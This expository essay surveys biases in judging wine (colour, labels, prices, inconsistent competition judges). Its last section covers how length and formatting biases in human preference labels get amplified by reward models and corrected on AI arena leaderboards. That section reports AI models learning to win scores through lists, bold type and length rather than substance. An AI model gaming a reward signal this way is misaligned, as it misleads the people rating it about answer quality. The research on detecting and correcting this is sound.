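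Colour swayed the experts. They rated the dyed Chardonnay higher on their white-wine words when they could not see it, and the gap between their ratings on white-wine and red-wine words depended significantly on the type of glass (p = 0.0005). But even in clear glasses, where the wine looked red, they rated it higher on their white-wine words than on their red-wine words, so it still smelled more like a Chardonnay than a Pinot Noir to them.

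The glass had no significant effect on the social drinkers' ratings (p = 0.39), but they weren't necessarily better at ignoring color. They gave the dyed wine similar ratings on both kinds of words and found the task very difficult. Parr and colleagues suggest that the red color confused them, but that is hard to reconcile with their ratings of the dyed wine, which hardly changed when they couldn't see it.

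Wang and Spence ran a larger experiment in 2019, which Spence (2020), in *Wine psychology*, describes. They gave 168 people a white wine, a rosé, and the white wine dyed to look like the rosé. The participants, who did not know about the dye, chose three smell words and three flavor words for each wine from a long list. By their own account, 22 were beginners, 62 were intermediates and 79 were experts, while five did not say. The table shows how similar each group's smell words were for different pairs of wines, where 1 means identical:

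| Wines compared | Beginners | Intermediates and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rosé and undyed white | 0.64 | 0.43 and 0.48 |
| Rosé and dyed white | 0.59 | 0.89 in both groups |

Dyeing the white wine led the two experienced groups to describe it in nearly the same way as the rosé, but it did not bring beginners' descriptions of the two wines any closer together. Participants liked the dyed wine less than the undyed white or the rosé and found it harder to describe than the rosé, so they may have sensed something was wrong with it.

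The difference between experts and beginners is uncertain because there were few beginners. Bortolotti and colleagues reanalysed the data by measuring how much closer the dyed wine's smell words were to the rosé's than to the white wine's. The experts' score was 0.32 higher than the beginners', but the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.64. When they used the original paper's seven broader word categories, the difference was 0.40, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.72. The groups differed much less in their flavour words.

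Expertise does not seem to protect tasters from the effect of colour and may strengthen it. In a 1963 experiment with dyed white wines, cited by Parr and colleagues, colour influenced experienced tasters' judgments of sweetness more than inexperienced drinkers'. But an effect is harder to detect in beginners who can barely tell two wines apart. Bortolotti and colleagues also note that neither the 2003 nor the 2019 study directly tested whether colour affected experts more than novices.

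### How color could guide the nose

The usual explanation is that tasters have learned what to expect from a wine's colour. Red reminds them of a typical red wine, so they expect plum or cherry before smelling anything. Colour easily sways judgments of smell because smells are hard to put into words. Even trained people can identify only three or four components in a mixture of odours, and they usually name a smell after an object that has it. Chase's graders seem to have done something similar when they filled the gaps in messy essays with what they expected of the student.

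Twistel and colleagues suggest that the expectation works by directing attention. When they served the wines in black glasses, people detected some red-wine smells in the white wine too, though more weakly than in the red. If so, someone who smells raspberry in a dyed white wine may be noticing a smell that is really there.

Colour may instead change only the words people choose. Morrot and colleagues think the effect arises when people put a smell into words. The experiments with experts all measured smell through words, so they cannot show whether colour also changes what experts smell. Bortolotti and colleagues propose a test in which tasters respond without words. If the effect disappeared, colour would probably be influencing vocabulary rather than smell. This matters for wine competitions because a judge who merely writes "cherry" instead of "peach" might still give the wine the same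 score.

### Why experts use color

A wine's colour is normally a useful clue to its smell. According to Spence, white wines darken with age while red wines grow paler, warmer regions tend to produce deeper colours, and a bluish tint suggests a young red. Age, climate and grape variety also affect the smell, so a taster who knows these patterns can predict part of it by looking.

Bortolotti and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this knowledge can make a taster both more accurate and easier to mislead. Suppose the smells of different wines have variance V, the taster's nose makes random errors with variance N, and the taster has learned that colour and smell have correlation ρ. Among wines of the same colour, the variance in smell is then V(1 − ρ²). The best estimate of a wine's smell combines what the nose detects with what the colour predicts, and gives more weight to the colour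 when N is large or V(1 − ρ²) is small.

Now dye a white wine to look like a rosé. Let D be the share of the distance from the white's smell to the rosé's that the taster's estimate moves. Leaving out small errors in seeing the color,

D = ρN / (ρN + V(1 − ρ²)).

If V and N are both 1, a novice who has learned a correlation of 0.3 moves 25% of the way toward the rosé, while an expert who has learned a correlation of 0.8 moves 69%. With real wines, the expert's knowledge almost doubles their ability to distinguish the rosé from the white. A better sense of smell, represented by a lower N, would also help with real wines, but it would make the dye less misleading. Cutting N to 0.36 lowers the novice's shift from 25% to 11%.

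This fits Wang and Spence's results. The experienced groups differed more than beginners in how they described the real white and the real rosé, and the dye also influenced them more. But knowing more colour-related words could produce the same pattern. The model's values are invented, and nobody has measured how strong a correlation experts have learned.

### Opaque glasses as a remedy

Opaque glasses are a form of blinding and are probably more reliable than a warning. Parr and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which colour still influenced people's judgments of flavoured drinks after they had learned it might be misleading. The glasses hide only the wine's appearance, so a judge who knows its price or producer may still be influenced by that.

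Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *SENSORY EVALUATION OF WINE AROMA*, tested the effect of colour by using black glasses rather than dye. A panel of experts rated the smells of 48 red and white wines from around the world, first in black glasses and then in clear ones. Once the experts could see the wines, their ratings for citrus and other light-coloured fruit generally rose for white wines and fell for red ones. Ratings for red fruit, dark fruit and oak moved the other way. The black glasses always came first, so practice could have affected the ratings, but it would not easily explain opposite changes for red and white wines.

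Nguyen and Durner conclude that words linked to colour do not help experts assess smell objectively. But if colour is informative, the second set of ratings could be more accurate. Comparing both sets with chemical measurements of the aromas might help settle this.

The experts still guessed the wines' colour when black glasses hid it. They rated three oak-aged Chardonnays higher for red and dark fruit than the unoaked white wines. Nguyen and Durner think the experts associated oak with red wine, decided that these wines were red, and then found the smells they expected. Reviewers of anonymous papers can be misled in the same way when they guess the wrong author.

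Tasters can often identify a wine's colour without seeing it. Morrot and colleagues estimate that people can tell red from white by smell about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Spence cites an experiment in which experts sorted red and white wines correctly by smell in black glasses but struggled with rosés. In *Beyond Sight* (Coman, Luchian and colleagues, 2025), 21 qualified tasters tried six red wines, six white wines made from black grapes, and a rosé. They could tell the reds from the whites in opaque glasses, and they described the wines similarly in opaque and clear glasses. But they tasted the wines as well as smelling them, and the reds were more bitter and astringent, so they had clues that smell alone would not give.

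For competitions, the effect on quality scores matters more than the effect on descriptions. *Perception of quality and complexity in wine* (Parr, Grose and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in which 22 wine professionals judged 18 New Zealand Pinot noirs in clear and opaque glasses. Pinot noir tends to be paler than other reds, and there is some evidence that this counts against it at wine shows. Colour was not a major influence on the professionals' judgments overall, but it did affect their ratings of wines at both ends of the price and quality range. Opaque glasses might still benefit a competition that gives medals to the best wines. The professionals also knew that every wine was a Pinot noir, so they could learn less from its colour than in a mixed tasting.

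Opaque glasses are a poor choice when judges should also assess appearance. They hide the wine's clarity as well as its colour, so experts lose a clue to its age. A competition could have judges score smell and taste from an opaque glass first, then score appearance separately from a clear one. Judges would have to submit the first scores before they saw the wine, and organisers would need to decide in advance how many points appearance is worth.

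## Wine labels, prices and blind tasting panels

A judge who has seen the bottle knows what to expect from a wine, even if an opaque glass hides its color. Frédéric Brochet, who also worked on the dyed-wine experiment, tested this by serving 57 people the same average-quality red Bordeaux twice, a week apart. One label presented it as a table wine and the other as a *grand cru classé*, a wine from one of the region's officially ranked estates. Fifty-two of the tasters gave it a higher score under the grand cru label.

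### One Bordeaux under two labels

Brochet and Morrot, in *Influence of the context on the perception of wine*, describe the experiment in a wine science journal now called *OENO One*. Their tasters were French oenology students, although popular accounts often promote them to wine experts. A longer description is in Brochet's *Chemical Object Representation in the Field of Consciousness*, an application for a prize, based on doctoral work. It doesn't say who the tasters were, but it counts the words in their notes:

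| Word | Uses for the "grand cru" | Uses for the "table wine" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 12 |
| Balanced | 36 | 19 |
| Woody | 28 | 2 |
| Complex | 16 | 6 |
| Weak | 9 | 27 |
| Fault | 8 | 19 |
| Flat | 7 | 15 |

The effect was probably large as well as consistent. Of the 57 students, 52 had a positive difference between their two scores. If the differences were normally distributed, their average would be about 1.35 times their standard deviation.

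The students seem to have tasted the "table wine" first, so something else that changed during the week could have contributed, though it is hard to think of anything that would shift 52 people's judgments in the same direction. The bigger limitation is that the study used one wine and one group of students. They were learning what a grand cru should taste like and may have felt they ought to find that taste. An unsure student could also reasonably have given a ranked estate the benefit of the doubt. The scores and notes cannot show whether the wine tasted better to them or they only wrote that it did.

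### Prices in a brain scanner

Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, scanned the brains of twenty people as they tasted wine through a tube. The participants tasted three wines but believed there were five, each at a different price, because two of the wines were presented at two prices. A $90 wine, for instance, was also presented as a $10 one.

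People rated the same wine as more pleasant, but not more intense, at the higher price. Activity also rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that responds to pleasant experiences. When the same people tasted the wines without being told the prices, their ratings were unrelated to the wines' actual prices.

Goldstein (2019), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, takes the scans as a sign that tasters aren't just pretending to enjoy expensive wine more. That is plausible, but the scans are weaker evidence than they look. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) point out in *How context alters value* that the brain's valuation regions respond to the value people expect as well as the value they experience, so some of the extra activity could come from expecting a $90 wine.

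Schmidt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 people and prices from €3 to €18. Identical wines got an average pleasantness rating of 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18. The gap is about 0.5 SD of individual ratings, based on the variances in their statistical model. Having to pay for the wine made no difference.

In a blind tasting a week later, the average rating was 5.03. This suggests that the low price reduced ratings by about 0.8 points, while the high price raised them by only 0.2. But if people rated more generously in that separate session, the comparison overstates the effect of the low price and understates that of the high price. The gap between the €3 and €18 ratings doesn't depend on the blind session.

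### Hearing the price before or after tasting

Researchers can also test whether price changes the taste or only the score by varying when they reveal it. If people learn the price after tasting the wine but before rating it, they can still adjust the rating, but the price can't have affected the tasting. Almenberg and Dreber (2011), in *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, revealed a high or a low price either before or after the tasting. Revealing the high price before the tasting raised ratings considerably, but only among women. Revealing the low price did not lower ratings.

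A similar experiment with beer supports the idea that timing matters. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) reports that people who learned before drinking that their beer contained vinegar rated it lower than people who learned afterwards. However, being told that beer contains vinegar is a stronger warning than seeing a wine's price.

I would not put much weight on the difference between men and women.

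### False prices at a public event

Tasting wine through a tube in a scanner, with a price on a screen, probably makes people pay unusual attention to the price. Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, tried false prices in a livelier setting, an open night at the University of Basel. Each of 140 visitors tasted six small glasses in random order. Three held an Italian red at 10, 32 or 65 Swiss francs a bottle, without a price. The other three held the same wines with prices, some of them false:

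| Wine | No price | True price | False price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 francs | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.04 (as 40 francs) |
| 32 francs | 2.68 | 2.66 | – |
| 65 francs | 2.36 | 2.60 | 2.36 (as 16 francs) |

The figures are average pleasantness ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. Quadrupling the price of the cheap wine raised its rating by 0.51 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 1.0. Cutting the price of the expensive wine lowered its rating by 0.24 points, which could easily be due to chance.

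Werner and colleagues conclude that a false high price shifts ratings but a false low price does not. Their data do not support that contrast, because the difference between 0.51 and 0.24 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.36. A safer conclusion is that prices shifted ratings by roughly a quarter of an SD on average across the two wines.

The visitors could taste differences between the wines. Even without prices, they rated the more expensive wines as more intense (2.73, 3.22 and 3.72), and false prices did not significantly change these ratings. But they did not like the more intense wines any better.

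### Whether low prices matter more than high ones

Goldstein's half-blind tasting uses only true prices. The taster sees two bottles, one with its label and price showing and the other in a paper bag, and says which wine is better. Both bottles contain the same wine. In a pilot with 53 economics graduate students and professors at Berkeley, 26% preferred the visible bottle when it cost $5, and 59% when it cost $50. Goldstein argues that a low price hurts more than a high price helps, much as people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain.

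The experiments on this question disagree:

| Experiment | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Little effect | Lower ratings |
| Goldstein | Weak preference for the visible bottle | Strong preference for the hidden bottle |
| Almenberg and Dreber | Higher ratings, from women | Little effect |
| Werner and colleagues | Higher ratings | Little effect |

Goldstein's results are less clear than the percentages suggest. Only 18 people were in the $50 group, so the difference in strength between the two effects is about as large as its standard error. When Goldstein asked what people would pay, the order of the two effects reversed. People offered $4.78 more for the $50 wine when they could see the bottle than when it was hidden, and $2.19 less for the $5 wine. The tasters also saw the label, so the price may not explain the whole effect. And they had to choose a favorite,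 which makes the size of the effect as hard to judge as in the dyed-wine experiment.

### What happens with trained tasters

The participants in these price experiments were all consumers. There seems to be no published experiment in which working wine judges scored the same wine under different labels or prices. This is a serious gap, since judges' scores decide medals. The closest evidence comes from students with some training, such as Brochet's.

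*The impact of wine tasters' expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay* (Masset and Raub, 2023) reports three experiments with 24 to 34 students at a Swiss hospitality school, who had all taken wine courses. In the third, much like a modern version of Brochet's experiment, students tasted the same red from the Languedoc, in southern France, three times, poured from a decanter, a €40 Ghemme bottle and a €150 Barolo bottle. They ranked it higher when it came from either Italian bottle than from the decanter, and nobody noticed that the three wines were the same.

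But the decanter always came first and the Barolo last, and the first experiment suggests that the order matters. Students tasted three wines blind, learned that a wine magazine had given them 93, 97 and 93 points, and then unknowingly tasted two of them again. One wine's rating rose from 70.7 to 83.8 points out of 100 and the other's from 76.1 to 86.7. Masset and Raub think the magazine's scores had raised the students' expectations. They may be right, but no group tasted the wines again without hearing the scores, so the students may simply have been more generous toward the end of the session, which could also have raised the Barolo's rating.

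The second experiment has the best design. It used two wines from Châteauneuf-du-Pape, to which the magazine had given 90 and 96 points. One group heard the right score with each wine, while the other heard the scores the wrong way round. Let *q* be the number of places by which students rank the 96-point wine higher because of what is in the glass, and *l* the number of places a wine gains from having the higher score attached. With the right scores, the better wine leads by *q* + *l*. With swapped scores, the worse wine leads by *l* − *q*. The regression estimates in an earlier version of the paper, Masset and Raub (2022), *How to really make a wine shine?*, give:

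| Students | Lead of the better wine, right scores | Lead of the worse wine, swapped scores | *q* | *l* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves good tasters | 2.18 | −1.58 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Others | 1.24 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

On these figures, the good tasters relied mostly on the wine and the others mostly on the score. This is the opposite of the paper's main finding, based on the first and third experiments, that experienced tasters adapt more strongly to what they hear. The estimates come from only 35 observations, and the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. The later wine also always had the higher score, so *l* includes any effect of order.

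Masset and Raub cite a 2018 study by Aqueveque in which experts relied less than novices on cues such as price. Expertise seemed to offer no protection against misleading color, and may have made tasters easier to mislead. It could offer some protection against misleading prices if experts have learned that price is a poor guide to quality, but nobody has tested this on professionals.

### How good a guide price is

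Blind tasting can show whether a wine's price indicates how good it tastes. Goldstein and colleagues collected 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States, where 506 volunteers tried 523 wines priced from $1.65 to $150. Neither the tasters nor the people serving knew anything about a wine except its color. Tasters rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great, and could not change the rating after discussion.

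About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a separate line for each group, with ratings from 1 to 4:

- Untrained: rating = 2.34 − 0.048 × ln(price)
- Trained: rating = 1.89 + 0.090 × ln(price)

A wine that costs ten times as much as another has a natural log price 2.3 higher, so it should score about 0.11 points lower with untrained tasters and 0.21 points higher with trained ones. Goldstein and colleagues convert these differences to four and seven points on a 100-point scale.

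The difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.015). The evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker, because the slope for their group alone differs from zero only at the 10% level. Training and price together explain 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so even a trained taster learns very little about a particular bottle from its price.

A false price can therefore affect ratings more than a real difference in price. In Basel, raising the stated price from 10 to 40 francs added 0.51 points on a six-point scale, or about 10 points out of 100. According to the equation for trained tasters, a wine that really costs four times as much should score only about 4 points higher. The comparison is rough because the scales and tasters differ, but it suggests that people who let the price guide them give it too much weight.

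Many drinkers would struggle to taste the difference between a good year and a bad one. Goldstein and colleagues describe tests in which Weil asked people to pick the odd one out of three glasses. Two held the same wine, and the third held one from a much better or worse year. The wine from the better year cost about ten times as much as the other. People were right 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. That is the result you would expect if only about 12% of people could tell the wines apart and the rest guessed. Those who chose correctly were about as likely to prefer the bad year as the good one.

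### The same wine three times

Professional judges at competitions taste blind, so labels and prices should not affect their scores. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested how reliable those scores are. At the California State Fair, panels of four expert judges tasted flights of 30 wines. From 2005 to 2008, each flight included three samples from the same bottle, and 65 to 70 judges a year scored them without knowing they were the same wine.

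Only about 10% of the judges kept their three scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, so a panel may be better at rejecting poor wines than at picking the best.

All three samples came from one bottle, so differences between bottles cannot explain the spread. But the judges' palates may have changed over the flight, and a wine can taste different after a sweet one than after a sour one. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the order of the wines, which organizers can control, rather than from the judges' lack of skill.

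Hodgson also checked what drove the scores in each panel. According to Masset and Raub, the wine was the only significant factor in 30 of 65 panels, while differences between judges also mattered in the other 35. Such differences do not necessarily affect a panel's ranking, because a judge who gives every wine three points less than the others do will not change the order if each judge scores every wine. But strictness does matter when a wine needs a fixed score for a medal, or when different panels judge wines that compete for the same prize.

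In a follow-up, Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed a minimum standard using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A judge's consistency can be measured on a scale that gives larger disagreements more weight. A judge whose repeated scores always match gets 1, and one who does no better than chance gets 0. Hodgson suggested that an expert should reach 0.7, which means the repeated scores differ from each other less than a third as much as they would by chance. Fewer than 30% of the judges in the two studies Hodgson examined met that standard.

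A competition could choose its judges by secretly serving them the same wine more than once and comparing their scores, but a judge who gives three samples the same score may just have been lucky. Consistent judges can also be biased. In a tasting where the labels are visible, a judge who always added five points for a famous label would still be consistent.

Results also vary from one competition to another. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, quotes an analysis of more than 4,000 wines entered in 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those won nothing at another competition.

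Luck alone could produce a figure like 47%. If every competition gave gold medals to a random 12% of its entries, a wine entered in five competitions would have a 1 − 0.88⁵ = 47% chance of winning at least one. The 12% is only an illustration. Competitions may also disagree because their judges like different styles. Either way, a gold medal is less informative to a buyer than it seems, because producers can enter many competitions and advertise only the one they won.

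### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging the scores of several judges is the obvious remedy for inconsistency. Suppose that judge *j* gives a wine the score

score = *q* + *b* + *e*ⱼ,

where *q* is the wine's quality, *b* is a bias that all the judges share and *e*ⱼ is that judge's random error, with an SD of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* scores has a random error with an SD of 4/√*n*, while *b* does not shrink.

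Now take two equally good wines, one of which has a famous label that earns it two extra points from every judge. The table shows how often it gets the higher average:

| Judges | Random error of the average (SD) | Famous label wins | Famous label wins in a blind tasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 64% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 76% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 92% | 50% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 50% |

A larger panel makes the unfair result more certain, because there is less random error to hide the bias. If the labels are hidden, a larger panel instead makes the better wine more likely to win. A wine that really is two points better wins 64% of the time with one judge and 92% with 16. A competition therefore needs blinding to remove the label's influence and several judges to reduce the effect of their inconsistency.

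The errors also have to be independent, and they won't be if judges talk before scoring. If each pair of judges' errors has a correlation of 0.3, the SD of a four-judge panel's mean score is about 2.8 points instead of 2.0, and adding 12 more judges only lowers it to 2.3. Goldstein and colleagues' rule of fixing the scores before any discussion costs nothing and prevents judges from influencing each other's scores.

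### Competition rules

Many international competitions follow a standard from the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), an intergovernmental body. It calls for organizers to keep the wines anonymous, serve them by category and use suitable tasting glasses. Hiding the label, producer and price removes the cues used in the experiments by Brochet and by Plassmann and colleagues, provided that nothing else identifies the wine. An unusual bottle can reveal the wine's identity even inside a bag, and so can a server who knows it. Organizers can prevent this by pouring out of the judges' sight and using servers who don't know which wines they are serving.

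Serving wines by category lets judges compare similar wines, but it also reveals something about each wine. Grouping by grape or style is hard to avoid if judges are to decide whether a wine is a good example of its type. Grouping by price would give judges back the price information that blinding removed.

Competitions usually serve every judge the wines in a category in the same order, which is convenient but can bias the scores. If wines served later get higher scores, as they may have in Masset and Raub's experiments, every judge favors the same wines, and averaging cannot remove the advantage. Giving each judge a different random order, as Werner and colleagues did, spreads the advantage across the wines. This makes pouring more complicated, but a competition could start by reversing the order for half of the panel.

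Glassware involves a similar compromise. Using identical glasses prevents any wine from benefiting from a better glass, but judges can still see the color if the glasses are clear. The OIV's score sheet for still wines gives 15 of its 100 points for appearance, so judges who follow it cannot use opaque glasses throughout.

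## Length and formatting in human preference labels

A wine competition can hide the bottle from its judges, but people who compare two AI answers can't avoid seeing how long each one is, and they usually see its headings, bold type and lists too. Developers train AI models on these people's choices, which can make a model use lists habitually even if the people only slightly prefer them.

### From a choice to a reward model

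A labeller reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Some labellers are crowd workers, whom developers pay through online platforms. Others are visitors to websites called arenas, where two anonymous AI models answer the visitor's question and the visitor votes before learning the models' names.

Developers then train a reward model, which scores each answer, to predict these choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's score plays the same role as a school essay's position in comparative judgment.

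Finally, they train another AI model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. This step can amplify labellers' tastes. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, labellers choose the one with a list 55% of the time. An accurate reward model will then give lists a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and the model in training can raise its score by that amount on every question by using a list.

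Developers usually limit such changes by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior. If, for illustration, labellers prefer lists by 55 to 45, lists have a score advantage of 0.20. With a penalty weight of β, the best trade-off between score and penalty then multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.20/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold, so a model that used lists in 50% of its answers would use them in 88%.

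### Votes for longer and more formatted answers

Longer answers tend to win votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside a chat application with users around the world. Answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The rest were ties. Nearly nine in ten of the users had a college education, so education alone does not seem to remove the preference.

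Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 French-language votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The figures control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | Allowing for other formatting | Also allowing for length and language |
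|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with many lists usually has more words and more bold type, so lists get credit for all three when they are analyzed alone. Even the 11% for bold type would raise a 50% chance of winning to only about 53%. A varied vocabulary had a stronger association with winning (+16.8%) than any feature in the last column.

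On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, length mattered most. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site, estimates a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. The French study standardizes differences in another way, so its figures are not directly comparable with these.

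A friendly tone seems to matter less. *Mind the Style* (2026) reports no significant difference in people's preference between a friendly chatbot and a direct one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have only a limited influence on preference labels.

Arena voters compare answers with different content, so longer answers may win because they are more complete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a matched-version experiment. The researchers had an AI model rewrite answers to add padding, a list, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. People then compared 100 pairs of versions for each feature, with three judgments per pair. Most were crowd workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies.

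The crowd workers tended to prefer the versions with lists. But across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was slightly negative (−0.12), so some of the other additions must have made answers less appealing. This fits the idea that long answers win in arenas partly because of what the extra words contain. However, the crowd workers had to justify their choices in writing, so they may have read more carefully than a casual visitor to an arena.

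### Confident wording and missed errors

A labeller who checks the facts should be harder to sway, but a confident tone seems to make people miss mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave AI models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, among other styles. Crowd workers from Prolific checked 1,500 answers for errors, and Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of them themselves as a stand-in for experts. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to respond, they found:

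| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They underestimated the error rate by 5 points for cautious answers and by 22 points for assertive ones. The researchers found errors in only 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so the 17-point difference between the two underestimates is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 32 points.

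The instructions also changed the content. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The result therefore depends on checking done by the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

The workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error. Experts working that fast might also have missed a lot. Hosking and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate expertise from time and motivation, so it cannot show that experts are immune to a confident tone.

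In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers and experts judge deliberately flawed answers. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. False claims often take research to spot, unlike short answers or grammar mistakes.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, at 0.68. This could mean a confident tone raises scores, or that good answers sound more confident. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores could learn to favor assertive answers, including wrong ones.

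### How reward models exaggerate the labels

A label records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can learn to score the formatting instead of the content. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that longer answers are over-represented among the answers labellers chose, which allows reward models to treat length as a sign of quality. Later work found that training on human feedback greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data.

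Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how few labels it takes to bias a reward model toward a format. They removed every example with lists or bold type from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. In 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for a list, the model scored the version with the list higher 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

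Next they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these equaled 0.14% of the original data, or about 100 pairs at most, the reward model preferred the list 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% it did so 77.5% of the time. Adding the same proportion of pairs that favored bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

This probably makes reward models look more fragile than they are in practice. The added pairs were the only ones with lists, and the answer with a list won every time. An ordinary training set would include many pairs in which it lost.

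Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train a language model, which made it use bold type and lists more often. This happened even with the reward model trained without the added pairs. The increase was larger when the language model kept writing new answers during training and was updated based on their scores, because it learned more efficiently which formats scored well.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people directly. In a sample of the models' training data, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

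The reward models also disagreed with the majority of the three human judges in 39% of cases, though some of this disagreement may not reflect errors in the models. If people are evenly divided about a pair, the majority of three is close to random, and even a reward model that had learned people's tastes perfectly would disagree with it about half the time.

Newer reward models can also err by penalizing length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on answers to mathematics questions that were lengthened but remained correct. An older model scored the longer answers higher, while some state-of-the-art models scored them lower.

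### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Arenas that rank models by votes face the same problem. If voters like long answers, a developer can move up the ranking by making its model write more. Some developers do tune their models for votes. In April 2025 Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, said that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

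In 2024 LMSYS introduced a statistical adjustment called style control. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(sA − sB + g × d)

Here sA and sB are the two models' skills, d is the difference in style between their answers, and g is the effect of style on votes. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. For length, LMSYS divides the difference in the two answers' lengths by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. It then standardizes the result.

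The votes themselves supply the estimate of g. Suppose model A always writes longer answers than model B, but by varying amounts. These figures are illustrative:

| A's extra length (d) | How often A wins | Log-odds of A winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 63% | 0.53 |

One more unit of length adds 0.25 to the log-odds, so g is 0.25. At equal length, A's log-odds would be 0.28 − 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.16, so A would win 54% of the time. If the two kinds of contest are equally common, A wins 60% of its votes. On the usual scale, where a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, style control would cut A's lead from about 70 points to 27. The real calculation does this for all models and several style features at once.

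When LMSYS first applied style control, some well-known models of the time changed places:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Zilinskas and colleagues found a similar effect in the French votes, which cover newer models. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When they also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

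The site, now called Arena, has extended the method since 2024. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone to the style features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began correcting some votes for two more biases, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as earlier replies in the conversation. But Arena left style control off its leaderboard for AI search in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently.

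### When the adjustment removes quality

Style control works as intended only if style is unrelated to quality among answers from the same model. That is doubtful for length, because a model's longer answers may include useful examples or explain its reasoning, and voters may be rewarding that content.

Suppose that, in the illustration, 0.15 of the 0.25 comes from useful extra content and 0.10 from length itself. The right adjustment would leave A with log-odds of about 0.31, or a 58% chance of winning at equal style. Full style control leaves it with 54%, so A loses credit for content that readers wanted. We cannot tell from the votes how to split the 0.25, because useful content and length increase together.

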